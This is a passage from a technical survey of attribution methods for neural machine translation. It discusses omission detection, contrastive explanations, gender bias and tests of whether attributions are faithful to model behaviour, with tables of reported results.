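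| Measure of importance | 5% of words flagged | 10% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients clearly scores best, even against erasure, which relies on reference translations. But its F1 of 0.342 could correspond to quite different numbers of correct flags and false alarms, depending on which sentences were counted. Suppose the sentences averaged 25 words. If all 500 counted, flagging 15% of the words would mean flagging 1,875, including about 415 of the 553 missing words and 1,460 false alarms, and random flagging would score 0.07. If only the 178 sentences with errors counted, the method would have found about 209 missing words with 459 false alarms, and random flagging would score 0.14, better than attention. The paper gives only F1, so a reader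 can't tell which case is closer.

False alarms are hard to avoid with this design. It flags a fixed percentage of words even in a perfect translation, and some source words rightly have no counterpart in English. Chinese words without a counterpart made up 17.6% of all source words and received 15.0% of the importance, so their scores were only slightly below average.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, use a test with a natural threshold. They delete a phrase from the source and check whether the existing translation becomes more probable. If it does, the translation fits the shortened source better than the full one, so it probably omits the phrase. Their score for a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the average log-probability of its words:

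$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose a system translates "Er sitzt auf der Bank im Park" as "He is sitting on the bench", leaving out "im Park" (in the park). Given the full source, a model might assign the end marker after "bench" a probability of only 0.1, because "im Park" is still untranslated. With "im Park" removed from the source, that probability might rise to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the average log-probability over the seven steps rises by ln(9)/7 ≈ 0.31, and the method marks "im Park" as missing from the translation.

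This method applies prediction difference to a phrase and a whole translation, and a negative result indicates an error. A grammatical parser supplies the phrases. Each must be an unbroken stretch of text, form a complete branch of the sentence's grammatical tree and contain a content word such as a noun or main verb, so the method never flags an article alone. To find additions, Vamvas and Sennrich delete phrases from the translation instead and score the source with a model that translates in the opposite direction.

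They tested the method on translations in which professional raters had marked errors, and compared it with a detector trained on artificial omissions and additions:

| Method | Omissions, English–German | Omissions, Chinese–English | Additions, English–German | Additions, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, F1 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Deleting phrases, F1 | 20.4 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

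In these scores, a detection counts as correct if a rater marked the same type of error anywhere in the segment. When linguists checked the specific phrases highlighted, 36.3% were real omissions in English–German but only 13.8% in Chinese–English. For additions, the figures were 2.3% and 1.2%, too low to be useful. The method did find some omissions that all three original raters had missed.

mBART50 scored translations that a different system had written. The method can therefore check the output of any translator, including a person, but it can't explain why that translator left something out.

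### Wrong alignments and wrong translations

Attribution might also reveal errors by pointing to the wrong source word. Li and colleagues used prediction difference to align each word of the human reference translations to the source, then compared error rates between correctly and incorrectly aligned words. In forced decoding, they counted an error whenever the model's top-ranked next word differed from the reference word. For the model's own translations, they counted as an error every reference word missing from the output, which also penalizes good synonyms.

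| Error rate (%) | Chinese, right alignment | Chinese, wrong alignment | German, right alignment | German, wrong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced decoding, all words | 34.87 | 49.24 | 23.63 | 35.64 |
| Forced decoding, source-driven words | 35.34 | 53.91 | 24.21 | 38.25 |
| Forced decoding, prefix-driven words | 32.86 | 43.99 | 26.40 | 32.38 |
| Model's own translation, all words | 31.72 | 40.73 | 23.84 | 40.09 |

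(One of the German figures for right alignments must be a mistake, since 23.63 should lie between 24.21 and 26.40.)

Errors were more common when the alignment was wrong in every row of the table. In one example, the model's translation omits the reference's statement that the newly elected Romanian president Basescu "faces" a challenge. Prediction difference had linked "faces" to the Chinese form of the name "Basescu" instead of to the verb.

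Li and colleagues conclude that "wrong alignment is more likely to cause a translation error", but their results show only a correlation. The translation error could instead cause the wrong alignment. If the reference word isn't the model's first choice, its probability must be below one half and is often tiny. Its prediction differences are then small and noisy, so the highest one may belong to the wrong source word by chance. This explanation fits their finding that alignments get worse as the probability falls. Rare or ambiguous words could also cause both problems independently.

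A fairer comparison would match words with similar probabilities. It would be even better to change which source words the model draws on and check whether its translations improve.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation*, come close to such an experiment. They train a small additional network to find the source positions that matter most. For each position $j$ at step $t$, it produces a mask $m_{t,j}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ with an equal share for each of the $n$ positions:

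$$\alpha^{\text{perturbed}}_{t,j} = m_{t,j}\,\alpha_{t,j} + (1-m_{t,j})\,\frac{1}{n}$$

The network learns to damage the translation as much as possible while keeping most masks close to 1. A low mask therefore marks a position whose attention weight the model can't do without. A second step then strengthens exactly those positions:

$$\alpha^{\text{corrected}}_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, e^{\,1-m_{t,j}}$$

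A mask of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a mask of 0 multiplies it by about 2.7. The model combines the corrected weights with the original ones. In the most successful version, a learned gate sets the proportions.

When translating a Chinese sentence about days of heavy snow, the ordinary model stopped after "caused many deaths", with most of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker. With corrected attention, it continued with "and traffic interruption", which is in the source. The gated version raised average BLEU from 48.24 to 49.00 for Chinese to English, and from 22.56 to 24.00 for English to Romanian, where training data was scarcer.

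This suggests, but doesn't prove, that misdirected attention causes some errors. The additional network has about 6 million parameters and trains together with the translation model, but Lu and colleagues don't compare it with an equally large addition that ignores the masks. Like attention weights, the masks aren't specific to the target word the model produces.

### Warning users about doubtful words

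Quality estimation (QE) means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference. *Perturbation-based QE* does this for each translated word by counting the source words that influence it, on the assumption that a good translation of a word depends on only a few source words. In the German translation of "My friend has a Ph.D. degree, and now she is a professor", "Freundin" (female friend) should depend only on "friend" and "she".

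The method uses a language model to replace each source word with up to 30 alternatives, one at a time, and translates each resulting sentence. If a target word almost never changes, the source word doesn't influence it. If it changes nearly every time, it is probably the direct translation of the replaced word. If it switches between a few versions, the method counts the source word as an influence. For German, the method gives a warning when a target word has more than two such influences.

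On ordinary errors, the method agreed with human labels somewhat better than the translation model's log-probabilities did, with a correlation of 0.287 against 0.241 for English to German. A detector trained on labelled errors reached 0.370 but did much worse on errors unlike those in its training data. The next table shows what share of wrong genders and wrong word senses each method caught in translations by a conventional Transformer and by Flan-UL2, a large language model.

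| Method | Gender, Transformer | Gender, Flan-UL2 | Word sense, Transformer | Word sense, Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.175 | 0.429 | 0.137 | 0.347 |
| Trained detector | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.290 | 0.177 |
| Perturbation | 0.391 | 0.658 | 0.339 | 0.709 |

The figures for Flan-UL2 are less impressive than they look. Only 4.2% of the words with warnings were gender errors, and the method issued about 16 warnings for every gender error, caught or missed. Flan-UL2 got the gender wrong in 52.5% of the sentences, so there were roughly eight warnings per sentence. The sentences are short ("The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" is typical), so most words must have had a warning. Many of these words may have been wrong in other ways, but a user could hardly find the gender error among them. For the Transformer, the same calculation gives fewer than three warnings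 per sentence.

The list of influences can be more useful than the warning. In one sentence, the system translated "housekeeper" with the feminine "Haushälterin", although the source refers to the housekeeper as "he". Replacing "he" never changed the gender, but replacing "chief", "gave", "tip", "was" or "helpful" sometimes did. The model evidently did not use "he", the one word that should have determined the gender. If the model gave the two forms nearly equal probability, almost any replacement could have changed the gender, so the result doesn't show that "tip" carries a gender stereotype.

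Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, put the warnings in the source sentence instead. Their system is for people who can't read the translation, such as a tourist asking whether a dish contains an allergen. It highlights doubtful English words before the user relies on the German, and suggests replacements with similar vectors. The doubt score is the gradient norm of the probability of the whole translation:

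$$U(x_j) = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial e_{j,k}}\right|$$

Here $e_{j,k}$ is entry $k$ of the word's embedding. A high score means that a slight change to the word would alter the translation's probability a lot, which Sible and Chiang interpret as uncertainty. He and colleagues looked for errors among the words with the lowest scores instead. The two approaches are compatible because they look for different errors. A model is insensitive to a word it skips, but it may be very sensitive to a word when it gives two translations of that word similar probabilities.

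The maximum F1 was 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two methods that use word alignments to trace improbable target words back to the source. GPT-4o labeled the errors with access to the reference translations. In the printed example, the system highlights "blooming", "cherry" and "blossoms", although only "blooming" is discussed as a mistranslation. Such false alarms do little harm because the user doesn't have to replace a highlighted word.

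The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so saliency scores shrink as the translation's probability falls. A 20-word translation has a total probability of 0.12 if each word has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.0008 if each has 0.7. A fixed threshold could miss errors in long or difficult sentences, where users most need a warning. Using the gradient of the log-probability instead would avoid this.

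Attribution can also be applied to a quality estimator, a model that reads a source sentence with its translation and predicts one overall quality score. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) attribute this score to the translation's words. If the estimator gives a low score because of particular errors, the attribution should reveal them, without anyone having to label errors word by word. The paper attributes the score to vectors inside the model rather than to the embeddings, because whether a word is wrong depends on the source and the rest of the sentence.

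For Romanian to English, a wrong word outranked a correct one 75% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with attention, compared with 54% for random scores. A model trained on word-level labels reached 88%. On Estonian and Nepali, the two attribution methods scored between 65% and 69%. Attention was at least as good as integrated gradients in two of the three languages, unlike in He and colleagues' test. These attributions show which words influenced the quality model, but not why the translator made the error.

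### Asking why one word and not another

An ordinary attribution score for "bench" mixes two questions. One is why the model mentions anything like a bench or a bank at this point, and the other is why it chose "bench". Contrastive attribution isolates the second by naming the alternative, called the foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapts the usual methods to this purpose. With $q$ for the model's output for a word (such as its probability), $y_t$ for the word it chose and $y_f$ for the foil, the contrastive gradient is

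$$g^*_j = \nabla_{e_j}\big[\,q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - q(y_f \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\big]$$

Its length $\lVert g^*_j \rVert$ is the contrastive gradient norm, and $g^*_j \cdot e_j$ is the contrastive version of gradient times embedding. For word removal, one subtracts the foil's prediction difference from that of the chosen word:

$$R^*(y_t, y_f, x_j) = R(y_t, x_j) - R(y_f, x_j)$$

The invented scores for "Er sitzt auf der Bank" show the effect:

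| Removed word | Score for "bench" | Score for "bank" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| "sitzt" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

"Sitzt" (sits), the word that separates the two meanings, now ranks first.

The score for "Bank" is still suspiciously high, since the word supports both translations. Removing it cuts the probability of "bench" from 0.70 to 0.05 and that of "bank" from 0.20 to 0.02. "Bench" is still 2.5 times as likely as "bank", compared with 3.5 times before, but the difference between their probabilities falls from 0.50 to 0.03 because both are now small. With base-2 logarithms, the contrastive scores are 0.49 for "Bank" and 2.13 for "sitzt", which is closer to what we would want. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which applies contrastive attribution to speech translation, also argues that the usual difference doesn't guarantee a truly contrastive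 explanation, and replaces it with another score.

The contrast adds little when the two candidates together have nearly all the probability, because their gradients are then opposites and the contrastive gradient is twice the ordinary one. It helps most when many other words are possible.

In the 2022 paper's translation examples, the deciding cues were often in the target prefix, the part of the translation already written. In one example, an English-to-French model had to translate "your" in either a polite or a familiar form. Ordinary attribution highlighted only English words, which don't mark the distinction. Contrastive attribution also highlighted the polite French words "Vous" and "pouvez" in the prefix. When the choice was between the pronouns "il" and "elle", it highlighted the masculine "nouveau vase" earlier in the French. These are single examples chosen for illustration, but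 they suggest that attribution should cover the target prefix as well as the source.

### Masculine and feminine forms

Gender suits contrastive attribution because the foil is obvious. In 2017, SOCRAT linked "charming" to the feminine "danseuse" but didn't compare "danseuse" with the masculine form. *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit for attribution, includes a test with Turkish, whose pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". A Turkish-to-English model chose "she" in only 5 of 49 sentences about occupations. The pronoun probabilities correlated strongly with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. These results are good evidence of bias, but they come from probabilities, so they don't identify the words responsible.

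Even when the source specifies gender, models often fail to use it. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun and counts a success only if the model gets the gender of the occupation right in both. All three models tested had low scores and often defaulted to the masculine. Scoring each sentence separately would hide this, because a model that always writes the masculine form would get half of them right.

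*What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) studies 60 English sentences from real texts, each mentioning one person, such as a writer or a consumer, without specifying their gender. For each sentence, 20 annotators had already marked the words that affected their impression of that person's gender. An OPUS-MT model translated the sentences into German and Spanish, and the first author rewrote each translation with the opposite gender.

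For each pair of translations, they computed the contrastive gradient norm where the two first differ, for example at "der" against "die", so both share the same target prefix. They rescaled the source scores to add up to 1, merged word pieces by adding their scores, and dropped articles, punctuation, the end marker and the noun for the person. In one sentence, about a "scotch maker" and a "consumer", the highest scores were 0.079 for "scotch", 0.075 for "maker" and 0.052 for "engage".

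No theory determines how high a score must be for a word to count as a trigger, so they tried four rules with various thresholds. They judged each by precision, here the share of selected words that at least one annotator had marked. The table gives the best result for each rule.

| Rule | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Top percentage of words (best at 5%) | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Single highest word | 0.817 | 0.879 |
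| All words above a fixed score (best at 0.1) | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Top words that together make up a set share of the total score | 0.817 | 0.897 |

The last rule, with the share set at 15%, had the best average over the two languages, 0.851, and they used it for the rest of the analysis. It selects just over one word per sentence, 72 for German and 67 for Spanish out of 1,055. With so few words, the differences between the rules could easily be due to chance.

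This procedure finds the threshold at which the model's ranking agrees most with the annotators. It can't show which words influenced the model enough to matter, and it makes the agreement look slightly better than it would on new sentences. A larger problem is that a word counted as a match if any one of 20 people had marked it, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. If they had collectively marked 70% of the words, words chosen at random would have a precision of 0.70, and the main comparison includes no random baseline. When a match required two annotators, the best precision fell to 0.69 for German and 0.78 for Spanish. Hackenbuchner and colleagues found a similar drop in the first version of the paper, which covered only German, from 83% with one annotator to 68% with two.

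The score also can't show which gender a word makes more likely, because a gradient norm has no sign. In their example "The patient went into labour", "labour" strongly suggests a woman. If a model still wrote the masculine "der Patient", "labour" could get a high score even though it made that choice less likely. This matters because the model chose the masculine for 88.3% of the German sentences and 83.3% of the Spanish ones, while most annotators saw the person as a woman in 33.3%. Many of the same words may influence both the model and the annotators, but towards different genders. Contrastive gradient times embedding would at least provide a sign.

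Verbs made up 31.9% of the model's words for German and nouns 29.2%, whereas people most often marked proper nouns and adjectives. More than 40% of the model's words had a direct grammatical link to the person, such as that between a verb and its subject, while people also used words further away. Part of the difference may arise because the annotators marked whole phrases, which Hackenbuchner and colleagues split into words.

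Leaving out the noun keeps the focus on context, but it removes the word that may influence the gender choice most. Much of the known bias is tied to occupations such as "doctor" and "nurse", so the study can't measure how much context matters compared with the noun. Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not claim that their scores are faithful to the model, and they call the study exploratory. It could now be repeated on the larger collection in *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026), which contains natural English sentences with no clear gender cues and contrastive translations of a subset into two languages with grammatical gender.

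## Testing whether attributions match the model's behaviour

An attribution can explain an omission or a gender choice only if its scores reflect what the model did. Most comparisons of attribution methods for translation have relied on AER, which measures agreement with human annotators. Since 2020, researchers have developed other tests that compare the scores with the model's behaviour. These tests often rank methods differently, partly because each test has its own biases.

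### The limits of AER

AER rewards plausibility, so a method that links "bench" to "Bank" scores better than one that links it to "sitzt" (sits), even if the model chose "bench" mainly because of "sitzt".

AER also skips target words that annotators linked to no source word, so it can't distinguish a good attribution for them from a bad one. A model still produces these words because of something in the source or the target prefix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, found that such words made up 4.7%, 7.8% and 9.2% of the target words in three test sets. One of their examples is the phrase "as a result of" in the English translation of a Chinese sentence about a crowded airfield and delayed flights. Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to this phrase.

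A high AER is also ambiguous. If a method links the earlier mistranslation "stabbed" to "Polizei" (police) instead of "einkesselte", the link counts as an error whether the method is wrong about the model or the model did rely on "Polizei". Testing several methods on the same model doesn't fully solve this, since a faithful method would report the model's odd dependencies and get a higher AER.

### Circular masking tests

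The masking tests described earlier need no annotators: the researcher removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls. Such a test is circular if the attribution method uses the same kind of removal. Suppose that the test replaces one source word with a zero embedding. The measured fall is then exactly that word's prediction difference, $R(y_t, x_j)$. Prediction difference ranks first the word $j^*$ for which

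$$R(y_t, x_{j^*}) = \max_j R(y_t, x_j)$$

so no other method can beat it. This would be true even if zero embeddings made the model behave erratically, so the victory provides no evidence that zeros are a good way to represent a missing word.

The guarantee no longer holds when the test masks several words, because their effects can overlap. In tests by He and colleagues, erasure performed best when one word was masked, but integrated gradients outperformed it when two or more were masked. A milder bias can still remain when the test and the method remove words in the same way, as Pham and colleagues found for replacements suggested by BERT.

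The opposite kind of test keeps the highest-scoring words and masks everything else. Li and colleagues tried this as a baseline. They kept one source word and one prefix word, and had the translation model predict the word it had ranked first when it saw the full input. They measured the result as perplexity. With $f_i$ for the model's original choice in case $i$, $W_i$ for the kept words and $Q$ for the probability of $f_i$ given those words, the perplexity over $N$ cases is

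$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log Q(f_i \mid W_i)\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct words is 1/5. Guessing evenly among all the words in a vocabulary gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size.

For a small German–English Transformer, the masked inputs gave perplexities of 54.3 with prediction difference, 193.4 with the gradient norm, 196.9 with attention and 13,400 with gradient times embedding. The last figure is worse than the 8,876 that would result from guessing uniformly among the vocabulary's 8,876 entries. To do that badly, the model must confidently prefer wrong words, which suggests that the test partly measures how the model reacts to heavily masked inputs.

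The ranking of the four methods was also unstable. When Li and colleagues randomly drew new test sets of the same size from a Chinese–English test set, the methods kept their order only 75.4% of the time.

### Training a proxy model on the top-ranked words

Li and colleagues blame these poor results on the mismatch between training on full sentences and testing on fragments. Their solution is to train a new network, the proxy model, for which the fragments are the normal input:

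1. Give the translation model a source sentence and a human-written prefix, and record the word it ranks first.
2. Use an attribution method to pick the $k$ source words and the $k$ prefix words with the highest scores for that word. Most of the experiments use $k = 1$.
3. Train the proxy model to predict the recorded word from the picked words alone.
4. Measure the proxy's perplexity on new sentences.

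For "Er sitzt auf der Bank", a method might pick "Bank" from the source and "sitting" from the prefix, and the proxy would have to predict "bench" from these two words. If the picked words determine the translation model's choices, a good enough proxy should be able to reproduce those choices.

In theory, the test calls for the best possible proxy. Li and colleagues approximated it by trying a feedforward, a recurrent and a self-attention network and taking the lowest perplexity. The design hardly mattered: for prediction difference on the small German–English dataset, the three perplexities were 5.8, 5.7 and 5.5. On larger datasets, they used only the self-attention network and trained it on samples of 1 million sentence pairs. The perplexities for the larger Transformers were:

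| Method | Chinese–English | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 7.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Gradient norm | 16.5 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Attention | 27.3 | 17.0 | 41.1 |
| Gradient times embedding | 263.5 | 197.4 | 163.7 |

For German–English, the proxy typically gave the right word a probability of 0.19 when prediction difference selected the words, 0.07 with the gradient norm, 0.06 with attention and 0.005 with gradient times embedding. On the small German–English dataset, this ranking held when the methods selected more words and when the translation model generated its own prefix.

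This is better evidence for prediction difference than a win in a masking test, because the method and the proxy don't remove words in the same way. Prediction difference chooses the words using zero embeddings, but the proxy receives only real words.

Li and colleagues stress that their proxy test can disagree with AER. On the large Chinese–English dataset, attention had a better AER than the gradient norm (42.1 against 49.3), but the gradient norm did better on the proxy test. This was the only difference in ranking across three datasets. Prediction difference came first and gradient times embedding last on both measures in all three, so for these four methods AER was a better guide than its theoretical weaknesses suggest.

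### The verdict on gradient times embedding

The perplexity of 197.4 is almost certainly for gradient times embedding without SmoothGrad. Li and colleagues define the score as the dot product of gradient and embedding, and don't mention averaging over noise. Their AER on German–English was 73.5, close to the 77.7 that Ding and colleagues had measured without SmoothGrad and far from the 36.4 with it. Ding and Koehn also say the proxy test is intractable for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients because it needs attributions for a large training set. SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies would need 600 million backward passes for a million sentence pairs with 20-word translations.

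The result confirms that the unsmoothed score is unreliable, but it doesn't show how the smoothed version would have done. It is also hard to judge how bad 197.4 is, because Li and colleagues don't report how well a proxy does with randomly picked words.

### Biases of the proxy test

The proxy test favours methods that consistently pick the same words for the same prediction. Li and colleagues counted the distinct combinations of picked words and predicted word in the small German–English dataset. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million, 77% of which occurred only once, compared with 2.62 million and 90% for gradient times embedding. They suggest this as a possible reason for the ranking, since a proxy learns repeated combinations more easily.

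But the source words that influence a model's output need not follow so regular a pattern. If "sitzt" mattered most for "bench", a faithful method limited to one source word would pick "sitzt", and the proxy would have to predict "bench" from a verb. A method that picked "Bank" would do better because it behaves like a dictionary. Keeping more words reduces this problem, since the method could then include both "sitzt" and "Bank".

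The picked words can also reveal the prediction if the method's scores depend on the predicted word, as prediction difference and both gradient scores do. If a method picked "sitzt" whenever the model predicted "bench" and "Bank" whenever it predicted "bank", the proxy could learn this code and get every case right, even if the picks had nothing to do with how the model decided. Attention weights don't depend on the predicted word, so they can't reveal it this way, which puts attention at a disadvantage. Nobody has measured how large this disadvantage is, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because gradient times embedding also depends on the predicted word and came last.

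### Feeding the maps to a student model

In their 2026 experiments, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whole attribution maps instead of the highest-scoring words. They used maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, to help an untrained model, the student, learn to translate. If a map captures how the teacher connects source and target words, it should be useful to the student.

They first rescaled each map so that the source scores for every target word ran from 0 to 1. They then combined the map with the student's raw attention scores in the encoder, before the student turned those scores into weights. They tried multiplying, adding and averaging the two, and replacing the student's scores with the map. The student received maps during both training and testing, when it had to translate new sentences. They measured a map's quality by the student's gain in BLEU over the same model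 trained without maps.

Multiplication worked best in nearly every case. With maps from Marian-MT, a teacher with 74 million parameters, value zeroing raised BLEU by 19.9 points for German, 27.1 for French and 27.9 for Arabic, all into English. Attention raised it by about as much, and layer gradient times activation came third. The next table gives the gains from multiplication in two further experiments. The first used maps from the larger mBART. The second used Marian-MT's own translations instead of human ones, both to compute the maps and to score the student.

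| Method | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic | Own output, German | Own output, French | Own output, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 25.3 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 19.6 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| Attention | 12.9 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 6.2 | 15.8 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.7 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 13.0 |
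| DeepLIFT | 2.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Gradient norm | 2.3 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| Input × Gradient | 2.1 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| GradientSHAP | −1.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues present the second experiment as a test of faithfulness, because the student has to reproduce the teacher's output rather than text written by a person. The top three methods are the same in all six columns.

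Attention's high rank depends on how the student uses the map. In mBART, attention gives the last source token the most weight for every target word. When the researchers added, averaged or substituted these attention maps instead of multiplying them, BLEU for German fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Value zeroing still raised BLEU by at least 14.3 points with each of these three methods.

### Information about the translation in the maps

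With value zeroing maps from mBART, the student reached a BLEU of 63.0 for French and 74.4 for Arabic, up from 27.1 and 40.7. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and a translator who hadn't seen the human reference would rarely match its wording so closely. The maps must therefore contain information about that reference.

By design, the teacher computes each map for a given translation, with one column for every target piece. The number of columns therefore gives the translation's length, and the high scores show the order in which it uses the source words. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle setting" and interpret the BLEU scores only as relative measures of quality. Even then, one map can score higher than another because it contains more information about the translation, rather than because it describes the teacher more accurately.

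The maps helped when multiplied with the encoder's attention, which supports the same conclusion. That attention relates source words to one another, while the maps relate source words to target words, so the product combines numbers with different meanings. Multiplying them probably helps because it gives the encoder information about the entire translation before the decoder produces a word.

The decoder's attention to the source is the natural place for such a map, because its rows and columns mean the same thing as the map's. Most of the maps lowered BLEU there. With multiplication, Marian-MT's attention maps lowered BLEU by 0.2 points for German, 7.2 for French and 14.5 for Arabic. Integrated gradients raised it by 2.6 points for German and 4.7 for French but lowered it by 11.2 for Arabic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map misleads the student once its output differs from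 the reference, because the remaining columns then correspond to the wrong words.

Random and nearly diagonal maps, given to the student as controls, lowered BLEU by about 2 to 4 points. This rules out the possibility that any map would help, but it doesn't show whether the useful information is about the teacher or only about the translation.

An earlier experiment comes closer to separating the two. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, built maps without using any translation model, by marking every pair of source and target words with the same part of speech. A noun in the source, for instance, matches every noun in the translation. They compared these with attribution maps reduced to ones and zeros, keeping only the highest score in each row. The students' BLEU scores were:

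| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Gradient norm | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Same part of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

For two of the four language pairs, the part-of-speech maps beat every attribution method, although they contain nothing about how a model translates. A large gain in BLEU therefore doesn't prove that an attribution method is faithful. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a part-of-speech map can mark many cells in a row and the attribution maps only one. For German–English and English–Danish, attention and value zeroing beat the part-of-speech maps, so attribution maps evidently contain more useful information for the student than matching parts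 of speech.

### Why attention, value zeroing and layer gradients came first

To explain their ranking, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small Transformer to reconstruct the attribution maps from the sentence pairs. For each target word, they checked how many of the three highest-scoring source words the network got right. Its accuracy on a method's maps correlated with how much those maps had helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Similarity over all the scores predicted the student's gains much less well. The three best methods also produced more concentrated maps, in which a few source words have most of the score.

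They conclude that a student benefits from maps that a Transformer can imitate. This is plausible, although each correlation rests on only eight methods. The conclusion also weakens the case for treating BLEU gains as a measure of faithfulness, because the test penalizes maps that are hard to imitate, whether the method is noisy or the teacher uses the source in a complicated way.

The layer at which a method measures influence also matters. Attention and value zeroing average over the teacher's layers, layer gradient times activation uses the encoder's final vectors, and the other five methods trace influence back to the embeddings. Layer gradient times activation has the same formula as Input × Gradient, but moving it to the final encoder layer added 3.5 to 5.9 BLEU points on human references, more than switching to integrated gradients ever did. The ranking therefore partly reflects which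 layer each method uses. It also omits the usual signed form of gradient times embedding, because all the gradient-based scores were vector lengths.

### Consistency under changes that shouldn't matter

In 2021, Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by making changes that should not affect a model's reasoning and checking whether the attributions stayed the same. They used language models that predict the next word, not translation models.

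One test swapped nouns without changing their number or gender. "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should both lead to "she" for the same reason, so corresponding words should get similar scores. The other test compared the original model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it, using the same text. The table gives the average correlations for a Transformer in cases where it chose the expected form. All three scores can be positive or negative.

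| Change | Gradient times embedding | With SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns swapped, number | 0.367 | 0.604 | 0.521 |
| Nouns swapped, gender | 0.545 | 0.775 | 0.542 |
| Smaller model, news, number | 0.160 | 0.584 | 0.239 |
| Smaller model, constructed sentences, number | 0.219 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Smaller model, documents, gender | 0.289 | 0.688 | 0.219 |
| Smaller model, constructed sentences, gender | 0.104 | 0.656 | 0.310 |

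SmoothGrad was the most consistent method in every row. It had also done best on the Transformer when Ding and Koehn checked whether the highest-scoring noun agreed with the predicted verb or pronoun. This is indirect evidence that the smoothed score would have done better than 197.4 in the proxy test, at least if translation models behave similarly.

The advantage didn't carry over to other designs. On a QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM, SmoothGrad picked a noun of the right gender in 79% of the constructed sentences, but its scores before and after swapping nouns correlated at only about 0.2. Its attributions for the QRNN therefore looked plausible but failed a basic test of faithfulness. Integrated gradients was more consistent on both the QRNN and the LSTM.

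Consistency is necessary for faithfulness under these assumptions, but it isn't sufficient. A method that always gave the first word a score of 1 and the others 0 would pass both tests perfectly. The smaller model had 4 layers instead of 16, and its perplexity on ordinary text was 24.9, compared with 18.0 for the original. It may reach its predictions differently, so some of the changes in attribution could be correct.

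### Different removals, different verdicts

Masking tests remain the most common way to check attributions for large language models, and their results depend on how the researcher removes words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured this on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using text classification tasks rather than translation.

For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. With $s(x)$ for the model's score for its prediction on the original text, $s(x_r)$ for its score on the altered text and $s(\varnothing)$ for its score on an empty one, they calculated how much of the prediction survived:

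$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of these selections that the attribution beats, so an attribution no better than chance should score about 50%.

In their example, attention picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The score for a positive review is 0.78 with the full text and 0.50 with an empty one. Deleting the other words leaves a score of 0.72 and a retention of 0.79, while replacing them leaves a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39. The win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement, although the model and the attribution are the same.

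The choice between deletion and replacement can reverse a comparison between attribution methods. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient score had 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore looks better than the gradient score under deletion but worse than random under replacement. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, switching the removal method moved attention's win rate across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's minimum for positive evidence.

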